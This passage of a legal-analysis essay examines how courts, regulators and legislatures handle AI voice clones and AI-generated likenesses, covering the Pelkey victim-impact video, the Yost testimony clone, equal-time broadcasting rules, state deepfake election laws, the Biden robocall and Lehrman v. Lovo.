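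*AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that Judge Todd Lang had nearly 50 written statements and heard ten people speak at the sentencing on May 1, 2025. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, then played a video that her husband had made from her script. A figure with Pelkey's face and voice said it was a version of him "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that in another life they could have been friends, and said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The video also included real footage of Pelkey.

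The family had asked for the maximum sentence. Wales was not ready to forgive Horcasitas herself, according to ISPR's *Family creates AI video to depict Arizona man addressing his killer* (2025), but she thought her brother would have been more understanding. The speech was therefore her best guess at his views.

"I loved that AI," the judge said. He called the forgiveness genuine and said he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. The defence had asked for seven years and the prosecution for nine, although early press reports gave the prosecution's figure as nine and a half.

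### Why the Arizona court vacated the sentence

Horcasitas's trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, told KVIA that he had no advance notice that the statement would use AI. He did not object at the hearing, so the appeals court could intervene only for fundamental error, a mistake serious enough to make the proceeding unfair. On September 30, 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing.

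The state had defended the video as reliable because it reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, because the two were close, and because it agreed with a statement Pelkey had written, which Pelkey's brother had read aloud in court. That statement was the state's best support for the script, but it also weakened the argument that the video was needed. The judge already had Pelkey's own words, so the video gave him little new information about Pelkey's beliefs and mostly made them more moving.

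The panel compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court decision about the murder of a police officer. The photographs showed the officer's children at his grave. They came close to being unfairly prejudicial but recorded a real event, whereas the AI video presented thoughts that came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister". The panel did not object to the real footage.

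In an interview for Gault's *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026), Wales compared the new technology to photography in the late 19th century, which courts took years to accept. The comparison works better for the real footage than for the AI-generated speech. Courts came to accept photographs partly because a witness could confirm that a picture matched what had been in front of the camera, but no witness could have seen Pelkey forgive Horcasitas.

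The panel's main reason was that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and the victim's own voice. If the client in the contractor's dispute had died, for example, her son might tell the contractor that she would have approved the extra work. The contractor would take this as the son's opinion, but the same opinion in her cloned voice would sound like her approval.

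### Disclosure and the effect on the judge

On appeal, the state and the family argued that the video clearly credited Wales as its maker, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). This is an important difference from the fabricated videos in *Mendones*, whose makers hoped to deceive the court. But the figure in the video also claimed to be "a true representation" of Pelkey, and the panel concluded that "no disclaimer could cure that error".

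That may go too far. A plainer script could have repeatedly stated that Stacey Wales had written the words, and the panel did not need to rule out every such video to decide this case. Still, Judge Lang's remarks suggest that disclosure offers limited protection. He called the video AI and, almost immediately, called its forgiveness genuine. He might have meant only that the family was sincere, and he did say that the forgiveness matched what he had heard about Pelkey's character. But he then spoke as if Pelkey had been there, mentioning what he had not heard Pelkey ask for.

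Before the ruling, some experts expected a judge to handle the video better than a jury would. Maura Grossman, who helped propose an alternative to the federal draft rule on deepfakes, saw no major legal or ethical problem with it. She told NPR that its impact was more limited because a judge was watching and the family had not submitted it as evidence, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). Wales, however, said "Our goal was to make the judge cry," according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025).

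The video's effect on the sentence is uncertain. Its words asked for mercy, yet the judge gave a longer sentence than the prosecution had requested. Simple Justice's *Using AI, Judge Considers Dead Victim Impact (Update)* (2025) concluded from this that the video may not have influenced him much. Alternatively, a likeable, forgiving victim may have made the killing seem worse and so lengthened the sentence. Ten speakers and the real footage could have had the same effect. Wales says the judge talked for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, although the excerpts in the opinion contain several references to it.

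The panel admitted that it could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but wrote that "there is no question it played a role". Its finding of prejudice is the weakest part of the ruling, since the video could have played a role without lengthening the sentence. But requiring Horcasitas to prove that the video added a year would have made the error almost impossible to correct, because judges rarely say how many months each statement added.

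The new hearing will not settle the question either. Gault reports that the same judge will preside and that Wales is prepared to read the script herself, which she says would be lawful. If Judge Lang again imposes 10.5 years, the video might have made no difference, or his memory of it might still influence him. The hearing had no firm date in early October.

Under the ruling, the family can still describe Pelkey, show real recordings of him and tell the judge that he would have forgiven Horcasitas. They only lose the ability to make him appear to say it himself. Wales argues that relatives have about two hours to convey a 37-year life to a stranger, and should have every opportunity to do so. That is a strong reason to let families use pictures and sound, but a weaker reason to let them invent a speech.

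### Joyce Yost's testimony in a cloned voice

The Utah prosecutors had much better grounds for presenting the words as the victim's own. On June 12, 1985, Joyce Yost testified under oath at a preliminary hearing that Douglas Lovell had abducted and raped her. She disappeared ten days before his trial was due to start. Lovell later admitted that he had murdered her in the hope that the rape case would collapse.

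Courts have sentenced Lovell to death twice, and both sentences failed on appeal. In 2024 the Utah Supreme Court overturned the second because testimony about religious doctrine might have improperly swayed the jury. Prosecutors in Weber County are seeking a third death sentence, and Yost's testimony is a key part of their case.

A transcript of Yost's testimony survives, but no sound recording does. At earlier hearings, people read her words aloud. In 2025 the county asked Judge Michael DiReda to let the jury hear them in a clone of her voice, which the county had made with ElevenLabs software from a recording of her police interview.

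KSL's *Tech experts warn against using AI clone of murdered woman's voice* describes a hearing on August 10, 2026, at which Lovell's lawyers called two experts. Sameer Patil, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, said people tend to treat AI-generated content as if it came from a person, even when they know it did not. He warned that jurors might react to the clone as though it were Yost. He also pointed out that a transcript does not record inflection or rhythm, so nobody can check whether the clone speaks her words as she did.

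The second expert, Kenneth Marino, also of the University of Utah, said that ElevenLabs does not disclose its training data. He thought companies probably use easily available recordings such as podcasts and YouTube videos. The defence had subpoenaed ElevenLabs for details.

Patil's stronger point is about delivery. Full details of the training data would help an expert explain why the clone speaks as it does, but they would not show how Yost sounded in court in 1985. Prosecutors could have tested the clone by having it read the words of the police interview and comparing the result with the recording. Even a perfect match would apply only to the interview, because Yost may have spoken quite differently to a detective than to a judge with the man she was accusing nearby.

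Delivery can change how jurors understand the same words. For example, they might draw different conclusions about a witness depending on whether she said "I told him to stop" angrily, flatly or through tears. Cloning programs can also produce several readings of one line. If prosecutors chose the most moving version, jurors would take the emotion in it to be Yost's.

After the hearing, ElevenLabs refused to license its software for this purpose, and on November 20 the county said it could find no other company willing to help, according to KSL's *Prosecutors abandon plan to use AI simulation of murdered woman's voice*. The judge therefore never ruled, and this case gives other courts no reasoning to follow. The outcome here, as in the Arizona case, did not depend on who owns the rights to a dead person's voice.

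### Real words and invented words

The two cases include four ways of bringing a dead person's words or views into court.

| What the court hears | Who chose the words | Whose delivery it is |
|---|---|---|
| Pelkey's brother reads Pelkey's written statement | Pelkey | His brother's |
| Someone reads Yost's transcript | Yost, under oath | The reader's |
| A clone of Yost's voice speaks the transcript | Yost, under oath | The software's, in her voice |
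| An AI figure of Pelkey speaks Wales's script | Wales | The software's, in his voice |

The Arizona court's reasoning applies most clearly to the last row, where both the words and the delivery were artificial. It would not necessarily exclude a clone of Yost's voice, because the words were her own testimony and the defence could have checked them against the transcript. Lovell's side may also have been able to question Yost in 1985, since lawyers can usually cross-examine witnesses at a preliminary hearing, whereas nobody could ask Pelkey whether he forgave Horcasitas.

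Horcasitas's lawyer could not have cross-examined Wales about her own statement, so the lack of cross-examination is not an objection specific to the Pelkey video. But when Wales speaks as herself, the judge can see whose knowledge her claims depend on.

A reader also adds emphasis that may be wrong, but jurors can see that the reader is someone else, so they are less likely to mistake a catch in the reader's voice for Yost's distress. Jurors hearing a clone don't have that reminder. Almost all jurors in a 1985 case would be strangers to the victim, and in the experiment on friends' voices, strangers tended to rate clones higher than recordings. This is only weak evidence about jurors, because the strangers in the experiment were not judging testimony.

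The clone's one advantage over a human reader is that it sounds like Yost, but jurors would learn nothing more from that about what Lovell did to her. Hearing it might remind them that she was a real person, which is a legitimate aim at sentencing, but the county could instead ask to play part of her police interview, which recorded her actual voice. A person can read the transcript of her testimony aloud at the hearing scheduled for September 2027.

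## The equal-time rule, the Biden robocall and a candidate's cloned voice

Voice cloning complicates the equal-time rule far more than US restrictions on robocalls, because it is unclear whether a clone of a candidate's voice counts as her "use" of a station.

### What counts as a candidate's "use" of a station

The equal-time rule comes from section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, and only legally qualified candidates for the same office can claim time under it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcast stations, enforces the rule. According to FCC guidance (2026), a rival gets comparable time and placement, but not necessarily identical airtime. The rival can appear for free if the first candidate did, and has the right to buy an advertisement on equal terms if the first candidate bought one. The rule does not apply to cable channels or online video.

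The *Guide to Political Broadcasting Rules* (2026), which the Washington law firm Lerman Senter wrote for stations, explains the main terms. A legally qualified candidate has announced that she is running, is eligible for the office, and has either qualified for the ballot or mounted a serious write-in campaign. She "uses" a station when it broadcasts a positive appearance in which her voice or picture is readily identifiable. The appearance doesn't have to concern the election, so if she speaks in commercials for her car dealership, her opponents can claim equal time. A fleeting appearance may not count as a use, and a clip of her in an attack advertisement doesn't count because the appearance isn't positive.

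A broadcast can be a use even if the candidate had no say in it. In 1976 the FCC's staff decided that stations showing Ronald Reagan's old films during his presidential campaign would owe his rivals equal time. An impersonation is not a use, because the candidate does not appear in it. When Kamala Harris appeared on *Saturday Night Live* three days before the 2024 election, NBC gave Donald Trump free time the next day. It had not done so for Maya Rudolph's impressions of Harris in earlier episodes.

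A clone is like an old film in that the audience hears what they recognise as the candidate's own voice, but like an impression in that the candidate never gave the performance.

In 1959 Congress exempted appearances in genuine newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries where the appearance is incidental, and on-the-spot coverage of news events from the equal-time rule. Lerman Senter's list of exempt programmes also includes candidate debates.

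A rival has seven days after a use to claim equal time. The station does not have to notify the rival of the use, but must record it in a public online file. A third candidate must also claim time within seven days of the first use, because the rival's reply does not start a new period.

A rival has seven days after a candidate's use of a station to request equal time, which is not long to find out whether a voice is real. Suppose a station plays a flattering recording of a candidate. Her campaign calls it a fake, and the station believes the campaign and so does not list the recording as a use. If she admits two weeks later that she made it, her rival has missed the deadline, unless the FCC makes an exception.

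Once a broadcast qualifies as a use, the station may not censor it, even to remove false or defamatory statements or the words of other people who speak in the same advertisement. In return, the station is immune from lawsuits over what it had to air, as the Supreme Court held in *Farmers Educational & Cooperative Union v. WDAY* in 1959. The injured person can still sue the candidate.

### The January 2026 guidance on talk shows

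In 2006 the FCC's Media Bureau decided that interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* counted as news interviews. Wiley Rein's *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* lists similar rulings for *Donahue*, *Jerry Springer* and Howard Stern's radio show. Most broadcasters relied on such rulings instead of asking for their own.

On January 21, 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau warned broadcasters not to rely on earlier rulings that exempted particular talk shows from the equal-time rule. It said each ruling applied only to the show in question, and that it had seen no evidence that any talk show now on television would qualify for an exemption. It added that a show "motivated by partisan purposes" would not qualify. The law firm Wiley Rein notes that the guidance gives no test for a partisan motive and does not make clear how it applies to radio. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, said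 the guidance did not change the law and called it part of a campaign "to censor and control speech".

Broadcasters became more cautious anyway. According to Lerman Senter, CBS did not let a Texas Senate candidate appear on Stephen Colbert's show. *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) reports that ABC's daytime show *The View* has booked fewer candidates since February. ABC asked the FCC to confirm that *The View* is exempt, citing a 2002 decision about the show. By July the public had submitted more than 77,000 comments on the request, according to *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026).

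*Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) links the unusual prominence of FCC chairman Brendan Carr to his public criticism of television shows and networks. In November 2026 a federal judge blocked the administration from challenging ABC's broadcast licences. According to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), she found that early reviews of the licences were retaliation for speech, including remarks by the hosts of *The View*. Whether *The View* is a news interview programme under section 315 is a separate question.

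The dispute matters for cloned voices because a candidate's appearance on an exempt programme gives opponents no claim to equal time, so nobody has to decide whether a clone counts as an appearance. If fewer programmes are exempt, stations will have to decide this more often.

### Four broadcasts with a cloned candidate

The FCC does not appear to have ruled on whether a cloned voice can be a "use". Suppose the contractor's client is running for Congress, and a local radio station receives four advertisements with a clone of her voice. In the table, answers with "probably" are inferences, and the others follow from existing rules on political advertising.

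| Advertisement | Does the station owe equal time? | May the station refuse it? | Who is liable if it is defamatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her campaign's, in a clone she authorised | Probably, to her rivals | Probably not | Probably the client alone |
| A supporter's, praising her in a clone she did not authorise | Probably not | Yes | The supporter and the station |
| Her opponent's, with his own voice and a hostile clone of hers | Yes, to her and any other candidate, because he used the station | No | The opponent alone |
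| An outside group's, attacking her with a clone | No | Yes | The group and the station |

A candidate who runs an ad in a clone of her own voice has chosen the words, paid for the time and asked listeners to hear the voice as hers. If the ad did not count as a "use" under the equal-time rule, she could campaign in her cloned voice without giving her rivals any claim to equal time. She would also lose the low advertising rates and the protection from censorship that candidates get. A station could argue that a clone is not an "appearance", but then her rights would depend on whether she read the script into a microphone or typed it.

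A candidate whose advertisement uses a clone of her voice can avoid dispute over whether it counts as a "use" under the equal-time rule by recording one sentence herself. To qualify for a station's lowest rates, a federal candidate whose advertisement refers to an opponent must include a spoken statement that she approved it. If she speaks this statement herself, the advertisement contains her real voice, so all of it is a use. It is also an open question whether a clone could validly speak the approval.

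**A supporter's clone.** If a supporter clones a candidate's voice without her involvement, the equal-time rule seems not to apply, because section 315 applies when a station permits a candidate to use it, and she has done nothing. The Reagan ruling shows that a use does not require the candidate's consent, but Reagan had at least performed in his films. Still, listeners can readily identify her voice in a good clone, and a rival could fairly say that an hour of flattering speech in her voice harms him just as much whether she or a machine produced it.

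Counting such clones as uses would also invite abuse. A friend of a candidate's opponent could get a music station to play a harmless clone of her voice praising the local football team, and the opponent could then claim free airtime. The narrower reading is therefore better, although the FCC could adopt the broader one.

The station can refuse the supporter's advertisement in any case, because stations have no duty to carry advertisements from outside groups. If it accepts one, it is as liable for the contents as for those of an ordinary commercial. An advertisement that praises the client can still do harm, for example if the clone endorses a policy the client opposes.

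In November 2025, the Senate campaign of Mike Collins, a Georgia congressman, posted an AI-made video in which Senator Jon Ossoff seems to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. The video appeared online, where section 315 does not apply. If Collins had bought radio time for the soundtrack and added his approval in his own voice, the whole advertisement would have counted as his use of the station, and the station would have had to air it, including the fake Ossoff.

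The station would have had to air the advertisement even if a perfect deepfake detector had shown that the voice was fake. It could have reported on the fake in its news coverage. It could also have told listeners that federal law required it to carry the advertisement, but only if it played the same notice before every candidate's advertisement for that office. A warning that singled out the cloned voice would probably have counted as censorship. Ossoff could have bought comparable time and sued Collins.

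The station's duty depends on Collins's real voice, not on Ossoff's cloned one. If a candidate for state office submitted an advertisement with only a narrator and a clone of his opponent, it would not be a "use", because the candidate himself would not appear in it. The station could then refuse it.

Federal election law also forbids candidates from fraudulently presenting themselves as acting for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission confirmed in an interpretation that this applies whatever technology the candidate uses. The ban may not cover an advertisement like this one, because a candidate who states that he approved an attack on his opponent does not seem to be presenting himself as the opponent's spokesman.

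In July 2023, Never Back Down, a group supporting Ron DeSantis for president, prepared a television advertisement for Iowa in which an AI-generated version of Donald Trump's voice criticised the state's governor, Kim Reynolds. Trump had written the words on social media but had not spoken them. Because the advertisement was hostile to Trump and came from an outside group, it did not count as his "use" of a station under the equal-time rule. Stations could therefore refuse it, and could be liable if they aired it.

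Lerman Senter advises stations to evaluate such advertisements closely and ask the group to support any controversial factual claims. Never Back Down could have passed that check by producing Trump's post, because the quotation was accurate and only the voice was fake. To catch cloned voices, a station also has to ask where the audio came from.

### The 2024 proposal to label AI in political advertisements

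In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring stations to ask every political advertiser whether its advertisements contained AI-generated content. If an advertiser said yes, the station would have to disclose that on air, using the FCC's wording.

The National Association of Broadcasters (2024), which represents stations, asked the FCC to drop the plan. It argued that stations could not check the answers, so a dishonest advertiser could deny using AI. It also argued that the definition of AI-generated content was broad enough to cover software that removes background noise from a radio advertisement. A candidate's real voice would then need a label if her campaign had cleaned up the recording.

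An invented example shows the combined effect of these two problems. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 advertisements use AI only for harmless editing, and their makers all admit it. Another 10 contain deceptive clones, and the makers of 5 of them admit it. Stations would label 605 advertisements, of which 5 (0.8%) would be deceptive. Of the 395 without a label, 5 (1.3%) would be deceptive, so a listener would be wrong to trust them more than the labelled ones.

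The association's legal objection was that the ban on censorship prevents stations from labelling candidates' advertisements at all. That is less clear, because the ban allows some additions. Stations already have to identify the sponsor of every political advertisement, even if this obscures part of a candidate's message. But the association distinguished announcements about who paid for an advertisement from announcements about its contents, and argued that Congress had never authorised the FCC to require the second kind.

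It also wrote that broadcast stations had aired "few, if any" deepfake political advertisements, and that nearly all such advertisements spread on social media, which the FCC does not regulate. The Never Back Down advertisement is one exception.

The proposal went no further under the next administration. Carr, who had voted against it, became chairman in January 2025. Lerman Senter's March 2026 list of stations' duties includes identifying sponsors but not disclosing the use of AI.

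### State election laws and the courts

More than half of the states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen cited in The Washington Times (2026). Unlike the FCC's proposal, these laws mostly cover what an advertisement leads people to believe, on social media and elsewhere. To apply one, a court usually has to find that an identifiable person never said the words. Federal judges have ruled against several of the laws.

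The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the state's Act 191, which applied from February of each election year until the general election. The law prohibited people from recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media" in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Such media included any digitally made advertisement that would lead a reasonable listener to believe that someone had said something they had not. Violators faced criminal penalties, fines and lawsuits.

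The media was lawful if it carried a disclaimer. Audio-only media had to include a clearly spoken disclaimer at the beginning and the end. A 15-word disclaimer takes about six seconds to read, so two readings would fill about 12 seconds of a 30-second radio advertisement. If the audio was made from existing recordings, the disclaimer also had to direct listeners to the originals. The maker of a clone might therefore have had to name the source of the voice sample.

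The definition did not mention consent. A candidate who typed a speech for her own clone might therefore have needed the disclaimer, since she had not spoken the words and wanted to change how people voted. Her best argument would have been that she engaged in the speech by writing and approving it, but the law did not address this.

The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics on social media, challenged the law before the 2026 election. The state replied that no reasonable person would believe satire, so the law did not threaten the two challengers. Judge Shanlyn Park disagreed, because readers had mistaken the site's articles for real news and the law had no exception for satire. This part of the decision concerned only whether the challengers could sue.

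On the main question, the judge ruled on January 30, 2026, that the law was unconstitutional. She held that it treated speech differently according to its subject and speaker, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

The law exempted broadcasters that had not helped to make the deceptive media. Some such exemption is hard to avoid, because without it state law could punish a station for airing a candidate's ad that clones an opponent's voice, even though section 315 forbids the station to refuse the ad. But the judge applied strict scrutiny partly because the law favoured some speakers over others, as this exemption did.

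In July 2024, Christopher Kohls published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used an AI copy of her voice to mock her. California then passed AB 2839, which covered deceptive election material in the 120 days before an election and required labels on parody. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez ruled for Kohls and other plaintiffs. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

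The judge's preliminary order in October 2024 left in place the requirement for spoken labels on audio-only material. The Washington Times (2025) reports that his final order, in August 2025, barred the state from enforcing AB 2839, and mentions no exception for those labels. A label may be the only way for a listener to know that a realistic voice recording is fake, even though it would spoil the joke in a parody. A law limited to recordings that are not recognizable as parody would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge, though it would still have to pass strict scrutiny.

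The judge had already ruled against a second California law, AB 2655, which required social media companies to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. That decision rested on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it would not protect whoever made the clone.

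Montana law requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements that contain AI-generated material. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters found the law likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026) and blocked state officials from enforcing it against Dan Bartel, a former legislator, and his political committee. The order protects only them (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

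The committee's advertisements were printed, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat cloned speech. One criticised a vote for higher gas taxes by showing a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), a page by the committee's lawyers. Voters would take that as a visual joke, but they would have much less reason to doubt a plain recording of the candidate promising to raise the tax.

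Minnesota's law remains in force. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it during a lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court's main reason was that the legislator who challenged the law had waited 16 months to ask for the suspension, which has no bearing on whether the law is constitutional.

### The Biden robocall

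On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The recording opened with one of his favourite expressions, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged Democrats to save their votes for November, although voting in a primary doesn't prevent anyone from voting in November. The caller ID showed a number belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

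The phone industry's tracing group followed the calls back through their carriers to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals. Phillips's campaign denied knowing about the calls. Kramer had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, and said he wanted to warn people about AI.

On February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law forbids calls to mobile phones in an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has consented or there is an emergency. FCC rules let political callers make up to three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent.

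The ruling added little in Kramer's case, because his message was a recording and the law already covered prerecorded voices. It matters more for software that generates speech during a live conversation. The ruling now carries less weight in private lawsuits, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of this law. A court would probably still reach the same result, since "artificial" naturally describes a machine-generated voice.

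The consent the law requires does not depend on whose voice is used. A campaign needs the same consent to call mobile phones with an unauthorised clone of Biden, a clone he has approved, a recording of Biden himself, or a machine voice that resembles nobody. In 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, used clones of his own voice to call residents in languages he does not speak. His approval of the clones could not replace the residents' consent to the calls. But a mimic who dials by hand and speaks live is not using an artificial voice, however much he sounds like Biden.

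The law requires recorded calls to identify whoever is responsible for them. But investigators can establish who was responsible from phone records, payments and witnesses, as they did with Kramer, without comparing voices.

The fines did not depend on recognising the voice either. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false number with intent to cause harm. The imitation of Biden mattered only as evidence of that intent. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million because it had vouched for the number without properly checking it.

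In the criminal case, New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, so the prosecution had to prove more than an artificial voice and a lack of consent. Kramer's lawyers argued that the Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, that Biden was not a declared candidate in it, and that the message never gave his name. The jury acquitted Kramer on all counts in June 2025 but, as with Cole's acquittal, the verdict does not show that jurors doubted whose voice the recording imitated.

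A state law aimed only at calls like Kramer's would have a better chance in court than Hawaii's. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a law could cover a false claim about the primary in any voice without restricting Kohls's parody.

The telephone law still requires proof that the voice was artificial or prerecorded. This was easy with Kramer's calls, because recipients could compare their recordings and hear that they matched. If software had held a different conversation with each voter, there would have been no matching recordings, and voters' impressions of the voice would be weak evidence. Better evidence would be the caller's account with a speech-generation company, or signs that one "person" had been talking to hundreds of voters at once.

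## Permission to copy a voice in Lehrman v. Lovo

A law against copying someone's voice without permission can work only if a court can tell whose voice it is, whereas robocall law treats every artificial voice alike. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two New York voice actors say that a company bought recordings from them for limited purposes, used the recordings to clone their voices, and sold the clones. In July 2025 a federal judge let their main claims under New York law go ahead but dismissed most of their trademark and copyright claims. The company filed for bankruptcy in May 2026, before any court had decided whether it broke the law.

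### Two jobs on Fiverr

Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the actors' account, which he had to assume was true at that stage. In October 2019 a customer on Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, asked Linnea Sage to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. When she asked how he would use them, he said they would "only be consumed internally". He paid her $400. In May 2020 another customer paid Paul Lehrman $1,200 for recordings, after promising to use them only for "research purposes". Neither customer revealed a connection with Lovo, which sold a text-to-speech program called Genny. According to the actors, one was a co-founder of Lovo and the other an employee.

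In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast partly narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. The podcast's makers had generated that narration with a Lovo subscription. Lovo was offering the voice under the name Kyle Snow, and a clone of Sage's voice under the name Sally Coleman.

When the actors' lawyers complained that August, Lovo replied that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings, with permission. A year later it argued in court that the actors had not plausibly shown that the voices were theirs and not computer-generated, according to Law360's *Lehrman et al v. Lovo, Inc*. But a cloned voice can be both an actor's and computer-generated. Lovo's earlier letter was better evidence of whose voices they were than any listener's opinion, because in it the company identified the recordings it had used.

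### The claims that survived

| Claim | Result in July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not a brand |
| Copyright, for playing Sage's own recording to investors | Survived | Lovo used part of the actual recording |
| Copyright, for training Genny | Dismissed, with a chance to amend | The actors did not explain how training works |
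| Copyright, for the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright does not stop anyone imitating a recorded sound |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | The law covers a clone of a living person's voice |
| New York consumer law | Survived | Lovo promised customers rights it may not have had |

The judge also dismissed several other claims, including fraud.

Trademark law protects signs that tell customers who is behind a product. The judge accepted that a voice can be such a sign, even if its owner is not a celebrity. But clients pay Lehrman and Sage for the tone and delivery of their speech, so their voices are mainly the product they sell. The judge compared this with a baseball calendar that contained photographs of Babe Ruth. The photographs showed what was in the calendar and did not suggest that Ruth had published or approved it.

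Copyright gives people little control over how their cloned voices are used, because it protects a particular recording and US law expressly allows a new recording that imitates the sounds in an old one. Sage could sue for copyright infringement over the clip of her real voice that Lovo played to investors in 2020, but neither actor could do so over the new speech that Genny produced.

The contract claim survived because the actors had asked questions and received promises in chat messages. Fiverr's standard terms let someone who buys a voice-over use it "forever and for any purpose" except commercials, unless the buyer pays for wider rights. Lovo argued that these terms allowed it to train Genny on the recordings, but the judge found it plausible that the promises overrode the terms. An actor who had delivered the files without asking questions would have had a much weaker contract claim.

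The strongest claim was under sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's voice for advertising or trade in the state without written consent. The judge rejected Lovo's argument that the legislature, by adding digital replicas of dead people in 2021, must have meant to leave out those of the living. New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as a living person's portrait, so the legislature had no need to say so.

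Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late. They had one year from first publication to sue, and Lovo had first published the clones well over a year before they did. The judge rejected this argument. Republication can restart the year, and Genny kept producing new speech in the actors' voices. Under Lovo's argument, a company could put a clone on sale, wait a year, and then use the voice indefinitely.

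The consumer claim concerned Lovo's promise to give its customers full commercial rights. If New York law required the actors' consent, those customers had paid for rights they did not get and could face lawsuits. The judge let Lehrman and Sage sue over this as Lovo's competitors because the promise may have drawn clients away from them.

### What happened after the ruling

The actors filed a more detailed complaint on July 31, 2025 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy*, 2026, and earlier posts on the same site). Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the training claim, arguing that the complaint still described no copying of the actual sounds (MLex, *Lovo moves to dismiss amended US infringement claims from voice actors*, 2025). Engineers ordinarily copy recordings onto their own computers to train a model, but a court would also have to decide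 whether that copying was lawful.

The judge had planned to hear the motion on June 16, 2026. On May 27 Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's property to pay its creditors. In its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), Lovo told the court that the filing automatically stopped lawsuits against it, and the judge stayed the case the next day.

Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities figure presumably leaves out most of what the actors might have won. Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* says the court listed the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, which usually means creditors can expect little or nothing. The actors had hoped to represent everyone whose voice Lovo had used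 without permission. If 1,000 such people split all of Lovo's assets equally, each would get about $245, less than Sage received for her recordings.

The stay does not protect Lovo's customers, but the actors would have to find them and sue within New York's one-year limit. The trustee might also sell the software, including the voice clones. A buyer would need the actors' written consent to use their voices commercially in New York, but the actors might not learn who the buyer was until they heard their voices in another podcast.

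### When two people sound alike

A claim over a copied voice generally requires an identifiable person, a copy close enough to evoke that person, a use that the law covers, and no consent to that use. The client whose contractor forges a voicemail could easily show that she never consented. But the New York law would probably not help her, because a private message about building work is not an advertisement and does not draw customers to a business.

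The best-known American case on close copies of a voice involved a human imitator. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that under California law a company may not sell a product by deliberately imitating a professional singer's voice if the voice is distinctive and widely known. California's statute on the use of voices did not help Midler, because the commercial used the other singer's voice. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency.

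Lehrman and Sage would have had trouble using the *Midler* rule, because few people outside their profession know their voices. New York's statute protects people who aren't famous, but it is harder to find listeners who can reliably identify a less widely known voice.

Judge Oetken raised a related problem when he rejected the trademark claim. Under the actors' theory, Sage could sue a new actress for using her own voice if it happened to sound like Sage's, because trademark law does not require the new actress to have known about Sage.

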